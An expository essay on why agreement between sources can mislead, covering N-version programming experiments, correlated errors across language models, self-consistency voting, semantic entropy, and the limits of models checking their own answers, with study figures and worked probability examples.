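An honest researcher can also introduce a bias by choosing which experiments to repeat. In a test of pod colour, Mendel found 60 hybrids and 40 pure-bred plants, the largest departure from the expected two-to-one ratio in that series. He ran the test again and got 65 and 35. According to Fisher, this is the only recorded case in which Mendel repeated a trial to check a ratio. Mendel reported both results, so readers can allow for his choice. A researcher who repeated only disappointing experiments and published only the second attempts would produce results that agreed too well,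 even if every count were accurate.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to prevent shared faults by keeping sources apart. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program for the same task without consulting one another, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong. Some engineers also proposed simplifying testing by accepting any output that two versions agreed on, so that they wouldn't have to calculate the right answer themselves.

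In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a separate, extensively tested program. They counted a case as a failure if any of the program's 241 output values differed.

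Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests, but they did so on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those tests, although less than one shared failure would be expected if their failures were independent.

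Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two checked for only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they found hardest.

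Differences in difficulty are enough to make failures coincide, even if programmers have nothing else in common. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and that no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would put joint failures of two programs at one in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. In general, if θ is the probability of failure on a given input, then

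P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Similarly, witnesses who are interviewed separately can still make the same mistakes if, for example, they all saw the crime in the same poor light.

The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Two programs that fail on the same test may produce different wrong outputs, so the 1,255 joint failures are not necessarily all false agreements.

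More testing can't easily settle whether a set of programs is independent enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Disagreement between programs is easier to use. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a set amount. Disconnecting is safe if the crew can manage without the system, but this design doesn't protect against an error that both programs make.

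In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 preliminary tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous, whereas Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguities in the specification.

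Voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one.

### Different language models, same wrong answers

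Language models from different companies differ in design but learn from overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs of wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models and usually with ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

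To see how such an overlap affects the value of agreement, suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of agreements that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 490 | 30 | 0.94 |
| Both err on 90 questions, matching 60% of the time | 490 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Both err on 200 questions, matching 60% of the time | 600 | 120 | 0.83 |

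Agreement is still better evidence than one model's answer, which is right 70% of the time, but the gain shrinks from 24 percentage points to 13. The last two rows differ because models can get the same questions wrong and can also choose the same wrong answers. The 60% figure covers only the second kind of overlap.

Models sometimes share a wrong answer because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose a particular wrong answer to each question. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted. The correction matters for deciding whether two models resemble each other, but someone who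 relies on their agreement needs the uncorrected figure, because a plausible wrong option can lead even dissimilar models to the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that models made matching errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. On the larger set of questions, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and a shared architecture about 8. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

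More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

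where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

The finding concerns only the mistakes that better models still make. Agreement between these models is not necessarily less likely to be correct, because they make fewer mistakes and so have fewer chances to share one. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models that all give the right answer appear to share a mistake.

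Shared errors also affect the grades one model gives another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct. This explains why Kim and colleagues found that models tend to overrate those less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade a smaller model from its own family and Llama-3.1-70B, made by Meta. It marked 71% of the smaller model's answers correct and 67% of Llama's, but on multiple-choice versions of the same questions the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine graders, models whose mistakes resembled the grader's received higher marks than their accuracy explained.

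High overlap limits how much anyone can gain by consulting several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although on other questions. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

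[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Averaging three forecasters with ρ = 0.77 removes only 15% of the variance, and adding more forecasters with the same correlation could never bring the reduction above 23%. With ρ = 0.2, averaging three forecasters removes 53%.

Choosing models that are less alike should help, but it isn't obvious which differences matter. Tieman and Markou compared two measures of difference, both based on the models' answers to open-ended questions. The first was how far the answers differed in meaning. The second was how little space a program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after a correction for how often each character appeared. Compression saves more space when texts share patterns of wording. Difference in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors. The pairs that differed most on the compression measure had about half as much excess overlap in their errors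 as the most similar pairs. This association was modest and does not establish that choosing models this way would prevent errors.

Even when pairs of models share few errors, all the models can sometimes fail together. Similarly, in the rigged line-up, a fault that occurs one time in a hundred has little effect on most pairs of witnesses but accounts for nearly all unanimous groups of ten. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all of them were wrong on 16, which no method of voting could have answered correctly. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted far fewer such failures, even when only one model from each company was included. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few cases.

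Voting can also fail when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may account for some of this difference, and finding the best model required an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting the votes could not show which one.

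## Repeated answers from one language model

Many methods for catching errors ask one language model the same question several times, which is simpler than consulting several models, and treat an answer that recurs as probably right. Repetition exposes many mistakes, but not the ones a model makes every time.

### Sampling

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the program that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this *sampling* and each complete answer a *sample*. Every choice affects the probabilities of later tokens, so a different word early in an answer can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion.

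A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the program uses these figures as they are, and two samples agree 46% of the time. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two samples agree 65% of the time. Near zero, it picks Canberra every time. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent without giving the model any more information about Australia.

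### Taking a vote

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency* in 2022. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled several such responses and took the most common final answer. This improved accuracy on reasoning problems. The usual explanation is that several different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones.

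How much a majority vote helps depends on how often the model answers the particular question correctly. The table shows the probability that the majority is right on a yes-or-no question.

| Samples | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose a test has 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second. The model gets 54 right on average if it answers each question once, and about 69 if the majority answer from 101 samples is used. The gain comes only from questions where the model already favours the right answer. On the other 30, a single answer is occasionally right but the majority answer is almost always wrong, so the expected score cannot rise above 70 however many samples are taken.

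### Measuring the spread of meanings

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or single letters. It is harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's the city of Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, deals with this by grouping samples by meaning. A second model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they go in the same group. In the simplest version, if a fraction pᵢ of the samples falls into group i, the semantic entropy is

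H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If ten samples all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0 bits. If seven have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the entropy is 1.16 bits, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 3.32 bits. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues used this measure to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A high entropy suggests that the model is making up its answer, because made-up answers tend to differ from one sample to the next.

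The entropy calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" have an entropy of zero if they all name Canberra, but also if they all wrongly name Sydney.

### Why samples are not separate witnesses

When a language model answers the same question twice, neither run has access to the other's answer, but both answers are drawn from the same probabilities. If the model has learned something false, every sample is likely to repeat it, whereas independent witnesses can have different reasons for being wrong. Given the truth, seeing one wrong sample therefore makes the same wrong answer more likely in the next, which violates conditional independence. Running one checksum twice violates it in the same way, but more completely.

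Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with ten possible answers. It always answers 60 of them correctly. On another 10 it has learned a wrong answer and always gives it. On the remaining 30 it picks at random. A single sample is therefore right 63% of the time. The table compares matching samples from this model with matching reports from independent witnesses who are also right 63% of the time and otherwise pick one of the nine wrong answers at random.

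| Matching answers | Probability correct, samples from the model | Probability correct, independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.85 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |

Most of the guessed answers change on the second sample, and most of the rest change on the third. After that, the unanimous answers come from the 60 questions the model knows and the 10 it reliably gets wrong, so the probability that a unanimous answer is correct stays at 60/70 even with more samples.

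Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that, as the number of samples grows, the share that goes to the most common answer approaches the model's probability of giving its most likely answer. This limit does not depend on which answer is correct. More samples therefore give a better estimate of how the model tends to answer, but leave open whether that answer is correct.

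With few samples, the winning answer's share also overstates how likely the model is to give that answer, because chance helps decide which answer wins. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the winner's average share is 0.67 with two samples and about 0.54 with eight. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend using the fraction of sample pairs that match instead, which on average equals the probability that two samples agree.

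The way a question is presented sometimes causes the same error across repeated answers. Language models given long texts can be sensitive to where in the text a piece of information appears. Byerly (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, found that self-consistency amplified such errors. Every sample is generated from the same text in the same order, so voting among the samples can't cancel a mistake that the order causes.

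### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated how often models repeat the same mistake, using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. For each question, they recorded the model's answer at temperature zero. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the mistake a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

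The table gives their counts for TriviaQA, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts. The share of wrong answers that are unanimous is P(pass | incorrect) for a check that requires unanimity, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous answer can be at most 1 divided by that share.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Unanimous share of errors | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
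|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% | 3.4 |

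The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In both families, the largest model makes less than half as many inconsistent errors as the smallest. Self-consistent errors rise sharply from the smallest models to the middle-sized ones, then level off or fall slightly. Part of the early rise may be because the smallest models seldom give the same answer 16 times in a row, right or wrong.

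Unanimity thus rules out fewer of a large model's mistakes, but a large model's unanimous answers aren't therefore less trustworthy than a small one's, because the large model is right more often. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its correct answers are always unanimous, and 32% of its errors are unanimous too. A unanimous answer is then correct with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.32), or about 0.93. All nine models date from 2024, and current ones may repeat their errors at different rates.

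Tan and colleagues give two examples of self-consistent errors. A model asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals answered aluminium every time, although the correct answer is magnesium. It also answered "new moon" instead of "full moon" when asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun. They found the claim about aluminium on blogs and in informal articles, which may have been in the training data. They suggest that the second error comes from confusing two related ideas, but point out that nobody could establish the cause of either error without access to the full training data.

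They then tested how well semantic entropy detects each kind of error, measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

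The second result is partly due to how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose ones where the samples agreed, so the semantic entropy of these errors is close to zero. Right answers can't have a much lower entropy, and some have a higher one because the model occasionally gets those questions wrong. Semantic entropy then ranks those right answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors, so it does worse than chance as a detector.

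Both kinds of error occur in practice, so the method's overall performance lies between the two. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors, which made up 79% of the total, and 0.52 on the rest. The weighted average is about 0.84. The method is still useful at that level, but it cannot detect about a fifth of the model's errors.

### What a second model adds

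Tan and colleagues also trained probes on labelled examples to recognise errors from a model's activations. The probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when tested on the same kind of question they were trained on. They then fed each answer to a second model and added a probe on that model's activations. This improved the score in every case, to between 0.81 and 0.93.

This works because different models often make different errors. Tan and colleagues measured how often another model repeated Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer in every sample. The overlap ranged from 5.4% for Llama-3.1-70B on general knowledge to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-14B on science.

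These figures can also be read as limits on a likelihood ratio. If Qwen2.5-7B has given the same answer 16 times, further samples from it will change little. If a second model gives that answer in every sample, its agreement can multiply the odds that the answer is right by at most about 19 (1/0.054) in the best case and about 3.5 (1/0.287) in the worst.

The overlap looks small next to the result from Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample, and their questions had no list of options to choose from. Their overlap therefore excludes a second model that gives the same wrong answer in half its samples, even though someone who asks that model once has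 an even chance of getting that answer.

### Popular misconceptions

If models pick up false beliefs from what people write, agreement should be least informative on questions that people commonly get wrong. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, little better than chance.

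Cho and colleagues didn't report semantic entropy on ordinary questions, but they did report another signal from the model's output, the probability it assigns to "true" when asked about a proposed answer. For Qwen2-7B, this signal scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard sets of questions and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. In their explanation, a model's output is as confident for a misconception as for a fact, so it reveals the model's beliefs but not whether they are correct.

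In these tests, Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers instead of letting the models write their own. That may be unfair to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's own answers vary and isn't designed to choose between two supplied answers. The result still fits the aluminium example. When a thousand web pages repeat the same mistake, every sample shares that fault.

The model may still contain the information needed to catch these errors. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on labelled answers scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models. But training the probes required known answers, and probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other kinds of question, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66.

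### Consistent readings of an eye chart

Some errors are unrelated to what people write. Opticians test patients who can't read by using charts of Es that each point left, right, up or down. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed such charts to four commercial chatbots, Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and asked which way each E pointed. Each chart had 61 Es, and on four of the charts they all pointed the same way, so a consistent reader should give the same answer 61 times.

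Wasif and colleagues called a reading of one of these uniform charts consistent if it gave every E the same direction. This measures agreement within one reply rather than between samples, and a model that has already written "right" forty times may be more likely to write it again. The table gives the results for the chatbots' default "fast" mode. The accuracy figures also include two charts with mixed directions.

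| Chatbot, fast mode | Consistent readings | Correct directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% |

A consistency check would have passed nearly every reading by both the best and the worst chatbot. All of Claude's readings of uniform charts were consistent, so passing has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Claude read every E correctly on the chart with Es pointing down but got every E wrong on the chart with Es pointing up, mostly reading them as pointing down.

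Gemini tended to answer "right". It did well on the chart where that was correct, but scored 11% on the chart pointing left, 1.4% on the one pointing down and 0% on the one pointing up. Its average over these four uniform charts was little better than the 25% it would have got by always answering "right". Its score of 68% on the mixed charts raised its overall score to 43%.

Slower "thinking" modes, which allow more time to reason, helped some chatbots. Grok rose to 96.6% and Gemini to 64.4%, while Claude barely changed and GPT fell slightly to 93.3%. Wasif and colleagues used the consumer apps and did not always record the version, so the percentages may not describe any particular model. The study is mainly useful for showing how much consistency and accuracy can differ on a task where the answer is easy to see.

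Comparing chatbots was more informative. Wasif and colleagues measured how often each of the eight combinations of chatbot and mode agreed with the most common answer across all of them. These agreement rates had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. But each combination had helped determine the most common answer, and the method works only when that answer is usually correct. If most of the chatbots had shared Gemini's tendency to answer "right", the method would have ranked Gemini near the top.

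### A threshold for trusting the majority

Agreement misleads when a model's errors collect on one answer. Khanbayov and Kurban turned this into an exact condition under which the majority must be right. For a given question, let P(c) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so that 1 − P(c) is the total probability of all the wrong ones. Let β be the probability of the most common wrong answer. The errors are spread at level L if

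β ≤ (1 − P(c)) / L.

With L = 3, for example, no single wrong answer accounts for more than a third of the errors. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, its probability is β, which is at most (1 − P(c))/L and so at most 1/L. The most probable answer must therefore be correct if its probability is above 1/L.

Suppose a model reads a value from a graph as 42 in 40% of its answers, and its errors are known to be spread at level L = 3, so that no single wrong answer makes up more than a third of them. If 42 were wrong, errors would have to make up at least 3 × 40% = 120% of the answers, which is impossible. So 42 is right, even though most of the model's answers are different. If L is 4/3, an answer must make up more than 75% of the total to be guaranteed correct. If L is 1, all the errors may be identical, so even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

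Calculating L for a question requires knowing the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on questions with known answers and applying the threshold to others. They measured L on charts that each model read eight times, using the cases where the majority was wrong. If one of the eight answers is right, six give the same wrong value and one gives a different wrong value, L is (7/8)/(6/8), or 1.17.

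The median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%. But a median can't support a guarantee, since half the cases fall below it. Between 27% and 31% of the wrong majorities had an L of exactly 1. For example, seven identical wrong answers and one right one give 88% agreement, well above both thresholds. A guarantee for all the charts would have to use the lowest L, which is 1.

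The theorem is more useful for explaining when agreement indicates a correct answer. Agreement is strong evidence on tasks where wrong answers tend to differ, such as long calculations that can go wrong in many ways, and weak evidence where one mistake is much more likely than the others. The theorem also gives a reason not to reward a model for agreeing with itself, since this can make it repeat the same errors more often. Fine-tuning one of the chart-reading models on its own majority answers did lower its accuracy.

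### Redrawing the question

Khanbayov and Kurban's charts also provide some of the clearest measurements of how well agreement between answers indicates that they are correct. A program drew each chart from known data, so it could calculate the exact answer to a question about the chart. It then redrew the chart from the same data in eight styles, changing features such as the colours, fonts, gridlines and plotting software. Any difference between a model's eight answers therefore had to come from the model. Khanbayov and Kurban generated three sets of 350 charts and tested three small open models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

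The table groups the charts by how well the model's eight answers agreed, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). For each group, it gives the percentage of charts that the model read correctly, meaning that more than half of its eight answers were right. It omits charts with lower agreement than these groups because they could hardly meet that standard.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
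|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 47.2% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 57.8% | 54.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 0.9–1 | 90.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| All charts | 64.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |

For the first model, near-complete agreement raises the odds of a correct reading from 1.8 to 9.5, a likelihood ratio of 5.2. The ratios for the other two models are 4.7 and 9.5. This is about as much evidence as the clerk's check digit provided, and it required no known answers. But only 27% to 41% of the charts reached this level of agreement, and the models still misread 8% to 14% of those.

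Redrawing the charts made agreement more informative. Khanbayov and Kurban also showed each model one version of a chart and sampled eight answers at a temperature of 0.7. For all three models, agreement among these answers predicted accuracy less well than agreement across the redrawn charts, with an AUROC lower by 0.06 to 0.16. A majority vote over these answers was also less accurate than a vote over the answers to the redrawn charts.

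| Model | One answer | Vote over eight samples | Vote over eight redrawn charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

If a chart's style leads a model to misread it, all eight samples can repeat the mistake, but redrawing the chart in another style may avoid it. Redrawing can't help with a misreading that every style produces. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models answered the redrawn charts at temperature zero. The researchers also haven't tested the method on charts from real publications.

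Changing the plotting software affected the answers far more than any other change. Two charts drawn with different software, Matplotlib and Plotly, led to different answers about 46% of the time, compared with 36% for two charts drawn with the same software. Most other features, including colours and fonts, had no clear effect. Eight versions of a chart that differ only in colour may therefore test a model less severely than two drawn with different software.

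A software fault in one study showed this. When Khanbayov and Kurban first repeated their study on three new sets of charts, agreement across redrawn charts predicted accuracy less well than agreement among samples. All three sets gave this result, and the researchers spent some time looking for an explanation in the wrong places. They then found that a missing pair of quotation marks in a script had stopped Plotly from working, so the program had drawn every chart in all three sets with Matplotlib. After they fixed the script and reran everything, agreement across redrawn charts was the better predictor on all three models.

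## A model that checks its own answers

If a model makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question can't expose it, but asking the model to check its answer might, because checking is a different task from answering. The verdict still comes from the same model, though, and its strength as evidence depends on how often the model passes its right answers compared with its wrong ones.

Suppose a model checks its own answers and approves 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If the model answers 60% of questions correctly, an approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 0.60 to 0.78. Five approvals would multiply the odds by about 76 if the judgements were conditionally independent, and raise the probability to 0.99. If the model only repeats its first verdict, five approvals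 multiply the odds by the same 2.4 as one.

Most checkers probably fall in between. Suppose 30% of wrong answers contain a mistake that the model never catches, and each check independently passes each of the other 70% with probability 1/7. A wrong answer then passes a single check 40% of the time. Five checks remove nearly all the wrong answers with catchable mistakes, but the original 30% remain. If the model always passes the same 95% of right answers, the ratio of the pass rate for right answers to the pass rate for wrong ones can't rise above 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, however many times it checks.

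### Ways of checking

The simplest method is to show the model a proposed answer and read the probability it assigns to the answer being true. Cho and colleagues found that this signal can be very accurate on ordinary questions but useless on questions about popular misconceptions.

In critique and revision, the model writes an answer, reviews it, and then answers again with the review in its context. This can improve the answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

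*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) cites several other methods that work backwards, asking a model to predict part of the question from its solution. Suppose a farmer has 23 sheep and sells 9, and the model answers that 14 are left. The model must then use the 9 and the 14, without seeing the 23, to work out how many sheep the farmer had at the start. If it had answered 13 by mistake, working backwards would probably give 22 instead of 23, which would expose the error. But if it had misread "sells" as "buys" and answered 32, the same misreading would lead back to 23, and the wrong answer would pass.

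Developers can also train a verifier on solutions that people or programs have labelled right or wrong. The verifier may be a separate model or the one that writes the answers. Either way, the labels provide outside information during training, but the verifier gets no more of it when judging a new answer.

### Early failures

Early reports that models could correct their own reasoning often relied on outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without this help on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions.

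| Model and test | One answer | Two rounds of self-correction | Correct answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The correct answer helps because it stops the model from changing an answer that is already right. Learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option on a multiple-choice question. Without this information, every model that Huang and colleagues tested on these two sets did worse after revising.

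A model that is usually right has much more to lose from revision than to gain. Let p be its accuracy, u the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and v the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Revision helps only if

(1 − p)u > pv, or equivalently u/v > p/(1 − p).

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly at first. Spoiling ten of those answers would have outweighed fixing all nine of its mistakes.

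Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to the wording of the prompts. On a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the original prompt. Adding these instructions to the original prompt raised the score from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured how well GPT-4 checked solutions to four kinds of puzzle. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two linked points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task disguised with unfamiliar names. A conventional program determined which solutions were right, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the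 published counts.

| Puzzle | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 5.8 |

For graph colouring, GPT-4's approval was slight evidence against a solution. The ratio for Mystery Blocksworld is very uncertain because GPT-4 accepted only three correct solutions and two wrong ones. On both tasks, it rejected nearly every correct solution. A checker that does this is almost useless for choosing answers, even if its rare approvals are some evidence of correctness.

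Stechly and colleagues then let GPT-4 revise its solutions for up to 15 rounds, until either GPT-4 or the conventional program accepted one.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks and reports the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Each kind of problem had only 100 examples, so the fall in Game of 24 was only two puzzles. Checking didn't help there despite its ratio of 7.6, because when only 5% of solutions are right, one that passes the check still has just a 29% probability of being right.

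The outside program's feedback mattered less than its check of whether an answer was correct. GPT-4 solved 40% of the graph-colouring questions when it answered each one up to 15 times without feedback, stopping once the program accepted an answer.

### Checking one step at a time

Later results were better, partly because researchers gave models a procedure to follow. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). For each move in a plan, the prompt told the model to look up the move's conditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting position. If the model rejected its plan, it tried again with the plan and the critique in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

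On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and followed the majority verdict, close to the 91.5% it achieved with feedback from a conventional program. On delivery-planning problems, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%. Gains were smaller on harder problems, such as a navigation task where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 43.5%.

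To find out what was responsible, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the checking prompt and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| What the checking prompt contained | Before checking | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and the three-step procedure | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
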